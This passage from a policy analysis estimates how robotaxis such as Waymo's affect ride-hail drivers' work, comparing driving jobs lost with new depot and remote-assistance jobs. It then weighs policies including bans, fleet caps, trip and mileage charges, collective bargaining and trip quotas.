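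Taxi drivers who lost work to Uber could drive for it instead. Those who switched were still classified in the same industry in the tax data, so the estimates already include whatever they gained from the move. Waymo has no driving jobs to offer today's drivers. If robotaxis took as many trips from them as Uber took from taxis, their losses would probably be larger than the taxi drivers' were.

So far, however, robotaxis have arrived on a much smaller scale than ride-hailing did. The number of self-employed drivers rose from just over 200,000 in 2013 to more than 680,000 in 2016, according to NBER, whereas Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026. Today's drivers are also more likely to have another source of income than taxi drivers were then.

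Robotaxis could also hurt people who have never driven for a living. Abraham and colleagues found that before Uber, few people who lost their jobs turned to taxi driving. Four years after Uber arrived in a city, losing a job in a mass layoff raised a person's chance of becoming a driver by an amount equal to 79% of the average rate. If robotaxis leave less work for new drivers, people laid off from other industries will lose a fallback.

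### What drivers do besides driving

Robotaxis still need people to do many tasks other than driving. Kaplan and colleagues at George Washington University took 11 robotaxi rides and interviewed 13 experts to find out who does them. The table summarises their findings and their views on which work is likely to last.

| Task | Ride-hail car | Robotaxi | Outlook for human workers |
|---|---|---|---|
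| Cleaning and charging | Driver | Depot worker | Companies may automate some of it |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic who also services sensors | Likely to last |
| Answering riders' questions | Driver and app | Remote staff and app | Likely to shrink |
| Advising a car that is unsure | Not needed | Remote staff | Likely to last, with more cars per worker |
| Dealing with flat tyres and crashes | Driver | Roadside worker | Depends on how often incidents happen |
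| Helping passengers in the car | Driver | Usually nobody | Hard to automate |

Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston found in *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (2026) that automation leads companies to regroup tasks across the whole service. They call one of these patterns "distributing", which presumably means that the driver's work is divided among several jobs. Some of the tasks are easy to overlook. Truslow and Higgins mention waking a sleeping passenger and closing a door left open.

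Helping passengers may be the hardest task to automate. One expert told Kaplan and colleagues that there is "very little technology out there that actually substitutes" for people helping people, and passengers' disabilities vary so much that one vehicle design is unlikely to suit everyone. Truslow and Higgins report that wheelchair users can't yet secure themselves in a robotaxi.

Robotaxi companies may not hire attendants to ride with passengers. In a 2021 survey of 1,694 people in the Washington area, respondents were on average willing to pay extra for a self-driving vehicle only if it had an attendant, according to Kaplan's dissertation, *AI Behind the Wheel* (2025). But Waymo has since sold millions of rides without attendants, often for more than Uber charges. Without attendants, passengers who need help are more likely to keep using human drivers. This protects some driving work,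 but probably only a small part of the market.

### Jobs in depots and remote centres

The best-documented new jobs are in Nashville, where Lyft's Flexdrive unit looks after Waymo's cars. In April 2026, Flexdrive announced more than 70 full-time jobs there for technicians, managers, fleet coordinators and maintenance specialists. Current or former Lyft drivers had taken half of the full-time jobs filled by then, according to *Flexdrive by Lyft’s Next Era of AV Fleet Management Starts in Nashville* (Parks, 2026). Lyft gives drivers priority for interviews. If drivers continue to take half of the jobs, they will fill about 35 in total.

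Chauncy Thompson, a former Lyft driver, now inspects, cleans and charges robotaxis and checks their tyres. He strongly prefers this to driving, partly because the hours are consistent, according to a Business Insider article recounted in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026). Lyft arranged the interviews, so less satisfied workers may not have had a chance to speak. In *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), a Waymo depot worker gives a less attractive account of the work, which has included cleaning human waste out of cars.

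The first person Flexdrive hired in Nashville was Jonathan Baines, who had driven for Lyft since 2016 and still does in his spare time. He became Flexdrive's operations lead, but he had also run operations at the department store Nordstrom, according to *The unexpected superpower behind Lyft's new AV depot* (Conlisk, 2026). His promotion is therefore weak evidence about the prospects of someone who has only driven.

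The companies that employ depot workers vary by city. Fortune (2025) reported that, besides Flexdrive and Avomo, Waymo planned to use the fleet company Moove and the car rental company Avis Budget in Miami and Dallas. Neither Waymo nor its partners appear to publish what these workers earn. Full-time depot jobs on a payroll normally come with the legal protections that contractors lack. But they have fixed shifts, which won't suit a driver who fits the work around another job or childcare.

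Remote assistance jobs don't have to be in the city, or even the country, where the cars operate. About half of Waymo's remote assistance workers are overseas, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report, based on responses from seven American self-driving vehicle companies, found that no other company used overseas staff for remote assistance. Waymo's overseas staff are in the Philippines and need a local driver's licence, not an American one. Waymo's team that deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions works only in the United States, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026).

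Companies also hire people to drive the cars while they map a new city and test there, but most of that work ends when the service opens. Many of the roadside workers Kaplan and colleagues describe used to be safety drivers, who sat behind the wheel during testing. Some companies have worked with community colleges to train mechanics.

Waymo's head of public policy, Justin Kintz, told Fortune (2026) that the company's spending on infrastructure also creates jobs outside its own operations, in the trades and in other work that doesn't require a college degree. Installing chargers employs electricians, but much of this is construction work that ends once the depots are ready.

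### Jobs lost and gained per 100 robotaxis

If 100 robotaxis each give 18 rides a day, roughly Waymo's national average, and half of those rides would otherwise have gone to human drivers, those drivers lose 900 trips a day. In the California data used earlier, drivers averaged about 16 trips in four and a half hours, so 900 trips take about 253 hours. That is about 1,770 hours a week, or 44 full-time jobs at 40 hours each.

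The next table estimates the new jobs. Flexdrive says only that the Nashville depot can support "hundreds" of cars, so the table assumes 300. It also assumes that one roadside worker is on duty for every 100 cars. Staffing one position around the clock takes 4.2 full-time workers.

| Work | Assumption | Full-time jobs per 100 robotaxis | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 70 workers for 300 cars | 23 | Same city |
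| Roadside help | One worker on duty per 100 cars | 4 | Same city |
| Remote assistance | One worker on duty per 43 cars | 10 | Half in the US, half overseas |
| Total | | 37 | 27 in the same city |

By this estimate, the city loses 44 full-time jobs' worth of driving and gains 27 jobs. The result depends heavily on the diversion rate, the share of robotaxi rides that replace human-driven trips:

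| Diversion rate | Driving work lost, in full-time jobs | Net change in the city |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | Gain of 9 |
| 50% | 44 | Loss of 17 |
| 100% | 89 | Loss of 62 |

The city gains more jobs than it loses only if the diversion rate is below about 31%. If the depot's 70 workers can serve 500 cars, the city gains only 18 jobs per 100 robotaxis, and that threshold falls to about 21%.

These estimates leave out new jobs in engineering, vehicle manufacturing and city mapping, most of which would be elsewhere. They also leave out the mechanics and car washes that drivers pay to look after their own cars, although some of the depot work replaces work these businesses do.

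The people who gain work are also different from those who lose it. The lost driving, equal to 44 full-time jobs, might be all the work of about 90 people who drive 20 hours a week, or a fifth of the work of 450 such people. Few of these drivers would want or get one of the 27 local jobs.

Staffing per car is likely to fall as fleets grow. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of 1.5 workers supporting each car at General Motors' Cruise. Waymo's remote assistance works out at about one employee for every ten cars. The difference is large, though the Cruise figure may include other kinds of staff.

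Companies have a strong reason to keep cutting labour costs. Even at $20 an hour, the depot workers in the example would cost about $9,700 per car per year in wages alone. In *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) built detailed cost models of a robotaxi service and a traditional taxi service. Kaplan concludes in a dissertation that includes this research that labour remains a significant cost for robotaxis, although they are still cheaper to run than taxis.

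### Forecasts of lost driving work

Early predictions of driverless fleets were wrong about the timing. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the number of human drivers soared while Uber and Lyft raised billions of dollars by promising such fleets. Tax records show more than 1.3 million self-employed taxi and ride-hail drivers in 2019, over six times as many as in 2013.

Some forecasts of job losses from automation sort occupations only by whether driving is their main activity. Kaplan and colleagues criticise this approach because it leaves out the other work drivers do. It also doesn't show how many robotaxis companies will be able to build, or when.

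The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of taxi drivers, including ride-hail drivers, would rise by more than 13%, or nearly 25,000, between 2023 and 2033, according to Truslow and Higgins. That implies there were about 190,000 drivers in 2023, far fewer than in the tax records, which include anyone who took in at least $1,000 in a year. The projection may therefore be a poor guide to the many people who drive part time.

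In 2025, Goldman Sachs expected the number of robotaxis in the United States to grow from 1,500 that year to about 35,000 in 2030, according to Fortune. At a constant annual growth rate, there would have been about 2,800 in 2026. Waymo alone had about 4,000 by October of that year, so the forecast looks too low to date.

The table converts fleet sizes into lost driving work, using the same assumptions as the example with 100 cars.

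| Robotaxi fleet | Full-time jobs lost, 20% diversion | 50% diversion | 100% diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (Waymo, October 2026) | 700 | 1,800 | 3,500 |
| 20,000 (Waymo's target for the end of 2027) | 3,500 | 8,900 | 17,700 |
| 35,000 (Goldman Sachs, 2030) | 6,200 | 15,500 | 31,000 |

These numbers are modest for the whole country, but the losses would be concentrated in a few cities. The San Francisco area has about 1,200 Waymos. If each gives 24 rides a day, the California average, and half of those rides would otherwise have gone to human drivers, the cars would replace as much driving work as about 700 full-time jobs.

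In Britain, delegates at a GMB union conference heard that robotaxis put more than 300,000 private-hire drivers' jobs at risk, according to Morning Star's *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer* (2026). If one robotaxi does the work of one and a half drivers, as in California, replacing that many people would take about 200,000 cars, ten times the fleet Waymo hopes to have by the end of 2027.

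## Which policies would change the outcome for drivers?

A ban on driverless rides protects drivers' work more reliably than any other policy, and in late 2026 New York and Washington, D.C. still had one. Most other proposals to slow the spread of robotaxis or charge them more have failed or stalled. Massachusetts and California let ride-hail drivers bargain collectively, which can raise their pay but doesn't stop robotaxis from taking their trips.

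### Who has the power to decide

In the United States, the federal government traditionally sets safety standards for vehicles, states license drivers, and cities regulate road use. A robotaxi is both vehicle and driver, so these roles overlap. Congress had not passed a law to clarify them by July 2026, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026).

States can usually overrule cities. More than 16 states have laws on self-driving vehicles that override local rules, and none of the 12 American cities with robotaxis in July 2026 could regulate them (Pickar, *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis*, 2026). Portland wants its own rules in place before Oregon's legislature meets in 2027. A state bill that failed in 2026 would have limited the city's powers. It would still have let Portland charge a fee per robotaxi trip, as the city does for Uber and Lyft (BikePortland, *A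 showdown looms over robotaxis on Portland streets*, 2026).

In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from the state Department of Motor Vehicles to drive its cars on public roads and from the state Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Cities can enforce traffic laws but have little other control. San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* proposed that the state limit each operator's fleet size, area and hours, and relax the limits in stages as the operator met safety standards. The authority's board approved the idea in September 2025, but only the state can adopt it. The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint's *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that San Diego's council also called for local control a year later.

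A new California law, SB 1246, gives cities a much smaller power. From July 2028, city attorneys can sue operators that break certain rules on emergencies and stalled cars, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). The legislature's summary includes no local power over permits, fleet sizes or fares. Cities supported the bill after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when robotaxis reportedly stalled more than 1,500 times and dispatchers waited up to 53 minutes for company help (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*).

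SB 1246 could still affect labour costs, because operators will have to send local technicians to crashes and other incidents immediately. If that requires one more technician on duty for every 100 cars, at $25 an hour, it adds about 8 cents per passenger mile in the earlier worked example, or 42 cents to a five-mile trip. The law will also require remote drivers to be in the United States, but it distinguishes them from remote assistants. Waymo says its remote staff advise the cars rather than control them, so this rule may not affect its jobs in the Philippines.

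**Federal law** could override state laws on self-driving vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February 2026, would do this and set national safety standards. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo and others pushed for the bill and that unions resisted it. The panel voted 12 to 11, and Debbie Dingell, one of the bill's two sponsors, withdrew her support and voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

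A separate transport bill passed another House committee by 62 to 2 in May, but its rules on self-driving cover commercial motor vehicles operating in interstate commerce. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was unsure whether Congress would agree on a broader law. If it does, the state rules most obviously at risk of being overridden are those that require a human in the car. Trip taxes and bargaining laws don't dictate how the vehicle operates, so they seem more likely to survive, depending on the federal law's wording.

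### Bans and human monitors

Waymo can't sell driverless rides in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City, then withdrew the plan in February 2026. The Star's *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026) reports that the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents 28,000 drivers, called the withdrawal sensible. Waymo said thousands of New Yorkers had tried its cars in other cities and wanted them at home.

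Waymo's eight-car test in New York City expired on 31 March, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani showed no eagerness to revive it, according to *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper, 2026). A bill described by the New York State Senate (2025) would require robotaxis in the city to get a licence from its taxi commission.

Washington, D.C. still allows self-driving cars only for testing, with a safety driver aboard. A bill to permit commercial service failed in committee on 12 November 2026 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*), amid a dispute over lost jobs and public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). Many of the bill's critics supported robotaxis but thought its terms were too harsh.

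Other cities have considered allowing robotaxis only with a person inside. In Boston, councillors proposed keeping them out until the city had studied the effect on drivers' jobs, and then requiring a human operator who could intervene (Claims Journal, 2025). Boston was still working on its rules in July 2026. Minneapolis's council voted to require human safety monitors, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the requirement, calling it a back-door ban. An override attempt on 15 October won seven of the nine votes it needed (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026). Supporters, who said the rule would protect thousands of jobs, plan to try again.

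The mayor was right about the economics. *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Minneapolis proposal would have required operators to pay monitors at least a minimum wage. In the worked example, a robotaxi covers 7.8 passenger miles an hour, so a monitor paid $16 an hour adds about $2.05 per passenger mile. That raises the total cost from $2.12 to $4.17, compared with $2.44 for a human-driven car at the median taxi wage. Few operators would launch at that cost, so the rule would protect drivers by keeping robotaxis out and would create few monitoring jobs.

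Drivers have more to gain from a ban on robotaxis where the law sets a high minimum for their pay, as in New York City, but the ban also denies riders a larger potential saving.

### Limits on fleet size

A cap allows robotaxis but limits how many trips they can take. The D.C. bill would have limited each operator to 200 cars at first. Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that, to add more, an operator would have needed an approved plan for parking, empty driving and fair service across the city. Paid rides could not have started before 2028.

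At Waymo's national average of 18 rides per car per day, 200 cars provide 3,600 rides a day. If half of those replace human-driven trips, drivers lose the equivalent of about 90 full-time jobs. A cap on each operator's fleet therefore limits drivers' losses fairly predictably, as long as the city also limits the number of operators, because ten operators with 200 cars each would have ten times the effect.

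Capping a robotaxi fleet hurts riders who can't get a car and the operator, which has to spread the cost of launching in a city over a small fleet. The cap also gives the operator less reason to cut fares, which helps human drivers compete, but part of the benefit goes to the operator.

Opponents of the cap made two other arguments. The Innovation Majority Institute, a policy group, argued that a few cars spread across the whole city would drive further to reach each rider, adding empty miles and worsening service on the outskirts. Institute for Progress' *Testimony on Washington DC's Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act* cited an estimate that even 2,400 robotaxis would be less than 0.5% of the cars in the District at midday. That is a good reply to the claim that a cap of 200 is needed to prevent congestion, but drivers could still lose a lot of work to 2,400 robotaxis.

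### A charge of $1 a trip

Suppose a city charges operators $1 for every robotaxi trip. The table compares the charge with the cost gap on a five-mile trip, using the worked example, in which the robotaxi costs $10.60. The second row adds the 70 cents per passenger mile that the platform spent on commercial insurance in the $20 trip.

| Driver's hourly pay after car costs | Cost with a driver | Robotaxi's advantage | Share closed by $1 |
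|---|---|---|---|
| $16.67 (median taxi wage) | $12.20 | $1.60 | 63% |
| $16.67, counting the platform's insurance | $15.70 | $5.10 | 20% |
| $25 | $16.80 | $6.20 | 16% |
| $26.73 (New York City's pay floor) | $17.75 | $7.15 | 14% |

The charge closes most of the gap only where it is small. The city would have to charge more than $7 a trip to close the gap completely at New York's pay floor.

With 50,000 robotaxi trips a day, about as many as Waymo provides in all of California, the $1 charge raises $18.25 million a year if the number of trips doesn't change. If the operator adds the full dollar to a $20 fare, and each 1% increase in fares cuts robotaxi trips by 2% (an illustrative figure), trips fall by 10% to 45,000 a day and the city collects $16.4 million a year. If half of the lost trips go back to human drivers, they regain 2,500 trips a day, the equivalent of about 120 full-time jobs.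 Assuming that half of all robotaxi trips would otherwise have gone to human drivers, robotaxis were taking 25,000 trips a day from them before the charge, or about 1,230 full-time jobs.

Drivers might not regain even that much at first. An operator with too few cars to meet demand would probably keep charging $20 and pay the $1 itself, so the number of rides wouldn't change. The charge would help drivers later if it led the operator to add fewer cars.

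A charge on every ride-hail trip, including those with human drivers, would raise more money but would not change the cost gap. Riders would probably pay most of the charge.

### Charges on miles

Cities also want to charge robotaxis for using the roads. Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* argues that American streets depend on money from drivers who buy petrol and pay for parking. It estimates that fees on one operator's fleet in California could have raised $17 million to $27 million. The League of Oregon Cities has asked for a road fee, according to BikePortland's *City Council cold on robotaxi bill as lawmakers set vote* (2026).

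The D.C. Council's bill, the *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), included a tax of 15 cents for every mile, with or without a passenger. In the letter introducing the bill, its sponsor wrote that the tax would encourage operators to reduce empty driving and avoid roundabout routes. Waymo drove about 8.2 miles per ride in California in the third quarter of 2026, and at that average the tax would come to about $1.23 a ride. The Innovation Majority Institute put D.C.'s charges at $1.65 on a five-mile, $15 ride, but that counts only the miles with a passenger and includes 90 cents from a tax that Uber and Lyft already pay. With empty miles included, the mileage tax alone would be about $1.44 on that ride.

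Each operator would also have paid $6 million in application and permit fees for its first three years, compared with $5,500 for a human-driven ride-hail service. For a fleet of 200 cars, that is $10,000 per car per year. In the worked example, the mileage tax and these fees would together add 67 cents per passenger mile, bringing the robotaxi's cost to $2.79. That is more than the $2.44 for a human-driven car at the median taxi wage, but less than the $3.14 when the platform's insurance is included.

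Business and community groups asked the council to replace the mileage tax with a fee per trip (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026, *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*). A trip fee is simpler, but it gives the operator no reason to drive fewer empty miles.

A charge on empty miles alone would do little to protect drivers unless human-driven cars were exempt, though it may be a good way to reduce traffic. At 15 cents per empty mile, the charge adds about 14 cents per passenger mile to the cost of a robotaxi that is empty for 48% of its miles, and 10 cents to that of a human-driven car that is empty for 40%. If both pay, the cost gap narrows by only 4 cents per passenger mile.

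*Regulating Robotaxis* argues for acting early because a few fleet owners can comply with complicated charges more easily than millions of car owners can, and because the industry will be harder to tax once it has many customers. The Institute for Progress instead wants equal taxes for all vehicles and, eventually, a congestion charge for the whole District. That would treat road use more fairly, but ride-hail drivers would have to pay too.

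### Money for drivers who lose work

The D.C. bill would have split the revenue left after administrative costs equally between public transport and education and training for drivers who had lost work or were at risk of losing it. One operator with 200 cars would have paid about $3.5 million a year in mileage tax and permit fees, so the training fund would have received at most $1.75 million. That is about $50 for each of the District's roughly 35,000 gig workers, but nearly $20,000 for each full-time-equivalent driving job lost. The fund could therefore help drivers who lost work a lot, but only if it didn't spread the money evenly across all gig workers.

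Finding those people is difficult, and someone who drives ten hours a week alongside another job may have no use for retraining. Cash payments based on trip records would suit part-time drivers better, but the city would have to work out how much of each driver's loss robotaxis caused.

The $1 charge would not raise enough to replace what drivers lose. If each lost trip would have left the driver with $7.80 after car costs, as in the $20 trip, losing 25,000 trips a day would cost drivers $71 million a year. The charge would cover about a quarter of that. Covering all of it would take $3.90 a trip, which is more than the robotaxi's entire cost advantage, before insurance, over a driver earning the median taxi wage. Many riders would switch back to human drivers, and the fund would shrink. However, a smaller charge might be enough to cover drivers' net losses, because those who found other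 paid work would need less compensation.

In Portland, the councillor Mitch Green supports large fees on robotaxi operators to pay for retraining drivers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comment on the Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* opposes spending the money on retraining and would give it to public transport or return it to riders through lower fares. A working retraining fund for ride-hail drivers would help to settle the argument, but one is hard to find.

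### Collective bargaining

American contractors generally have no right to bargain collectively under federal labour law, but Massachusetts voters gave ride-hail drivers that right under state law in November 2024. The App Drivers Union then won support from 32% of active drivers, above the 25% it needed, according to GBH's *Mass. rideshare drivers become first in the U.S. to unionize* (2026). The state certified the union on 22 May 2026 to represent all its ride-hail drivers, who remain contractors and don't have to pay dues.

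Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations' *Rideshare Driver Unionization* sets out what happens next:

1. The union and the companies negotiate pay, benefits and other conditions.
2. If they have no agreement after 180 days (18 November 2026), either side can ask for a mediator.
3. If mediation fails for 30 days, either side can ask for arbitrators to set the terms. Drivers first vote on whether to go to arbitration or remove the union.
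4. Drivers vote on any agreement that the two sides negotiate, and the state then has to approve it.

Only drivers with at least 100 trips in the previous quarter can vote. That is about eight trips a week, so most regular part-timers should qualify.

California has a similar law, and its labour board recognized a drivers' union in September 2026. Organizers are also campaigning in Illinois, according to PBS's *Uber, Lyft drivers in Massachusetts certify first statewide ride-hailing union* (2026). The lawyers MacDonald and Ring note that courts have not yet ruled on whether states can set up such systems outside federal labour law. A revised D.C. bill would have gone further by giving bargaining rights to contractors who maintain robotaxis as well as to drivers (Rogers, 2026, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). The committee rejected the bill two days after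 its sponsor unveiled that version.

Higher negotiated pay, like a wage floor, widens the cost gap with robotaxis. The union can't negotiate with Waymo over trips sold in Waymo's own app, because no drivers work on that app. It might have more influence over a platform that uses both drivers and robotaxis, if it could bargain over how the platform assigns trips.

The Massachusetts union represents more than 70,000 drivers, and its clearest effect on robotaxis so far has been political. The governor dropped a planned provision to legalize driverless ride-hailing after a state official met with the union and other labour groups, according to a *Boston Globe* report summarized in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). Keeping robotaxis out also strengthens the union's position in pay talks, because Uber and Lyft can't replace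 its members with robotaxis.

### Rules for dividing trips

A government could instead require platforms to reserve some trips for human drivers. Uber has proposed this in New Jersey, where human drivers would get at least 85% of trips during a three-year pilot. Such proposals are rare, and adopted rules are hard to find.

The proposal would have suited Uber very well, because a platform with thousands of drivers can easily meet the 85% requirement. Waymo's own app has no drivers, so Waymo would have had to recruit them or offer its cars through a company like Uber.

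A fixed share also doesn't guarantee drivers a fixed amount of work. If they make 100,000 trips a week before robotaxis arrive, the platform can give robotaxis 15,000 of those trips and still comply. Drivers keep all 100,000 only if total trips grow to about 118,000. The rule does stop the platform from replacing nearly all its drivers, which is the danger when a wage floor is close to the cost of a robotaxi.

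Truslow and Higgins, whose research Lyft funded, want policymakers to preserve fleets that mix robotaxis and human drivers, without setting the share of each. They argue that drivers on a shared platform keep their access to riders and can compete for trips, but this is true only if the platform lets them. Requiring the platform to send the nearest suitable car would protect drivers' ability to compete more directly than a quota would, but regulators would need its dispatch records to enforce the rule.

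### The case for and against protection

Robotaxis can do serious harm to drivers who depend on the work. Unions and drivers add that a decision to allow them may be hard to reverse. The Boston councillor Erin Murphy, quoted in Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*, wanted protections in place "before anything happens that we can't turn back from". Some unions also support safety rules well short of a ban. In *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer*, SEIU 1021 welcomed the new penalties for operators whose cars obstruct emergency crews.

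**Riders** bear much of the cost of protection. In the winter of 2025–26, a Waymo in the San Francisco area cost about $2.20 more than an Uber on average. People who knew both prices and still chose Waymo presumably valued it at least that much more, apart from any tip they saved. In the example, 25,000 riders a day would otherwise have taken a human-driven car, and on this basis a ban would cost them up to $20 million a year. The other 25,000, who would otherwise have travelled another way or stayed at home, would also lose something. These losses would grow if robotaxi fares fell towards the cost of running the cars. The figure for drivers' losses is higher, at up to $71 million, but it doesn't subtract whatever they could earn elsewhere.

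**Safety** could be a stronger reason not to delay. Gus Bilirakis, a Republican who chairs a House subcommittee, supported the SELF DRIVE Act, arguing that human error causes most crashes. *Regulating Robotaxis* adds that the average American car is more than 12 years old, while robotaxi fleets are much newer and operators can maintain them carefully. If robotaxis are safer, a ban also harms pedestrians and people in other cars.

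The safety benefit of robotaxis depends on how much safer they are per trip, not just per mile. In the worked example, a robotaxi drives about 15% further than a human-driven car for each passenger mile because it spends more time empty. Its crash rate per mile therefore has to be about 13% lower for it to be as safe over the same trip. The San Francisco authority counted 681 reported collisions involving self-driving vehicles in the city between July 2021 and May 2025, but said operators published too little about their mileage for officials to judge the risk. It proposed limits that loosen as a company shows that it is safe, which would address safety concerns without treating every robotaxi as a threat to jobs.

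**Disabled people** disagree about robotaxis partly because their needs differ. A blind person can't drive but may be able to use a robotaxi alone, and the Institute for Progress cited testimony from the National Federation of the Blind when it argued against the D.C. limits. Cassie Wilson, a wheelchair user who works for the nonprofit 1000 Friends of Oregon, told Oregon lawmakers that robotaxis were "just another transportation service that people like me cannot actually use". Waymo offered to refer riders who need assistance to other services, but Wilson said those were unusable or unreliable. She wanted robotaxi companies to help pay for accessible vehicles, as other ride-hail companies do. In D.C., the committee rejected the revised bill, which would have set a deadline for making robotaxis wheelchair-accessible.

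Delay can also last much longer than lawmakers intend. In 2020, the D.C. Council told the city's transport department to report within two years on how to allow self-driving cars safely. The report arrived in April 2026, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which wants legal deadlines for permit decisions. Most of the report dated from 2024, before much of Waymo's expansion, so it did not give the council up-to-date evidence about jobs, despite the delay.
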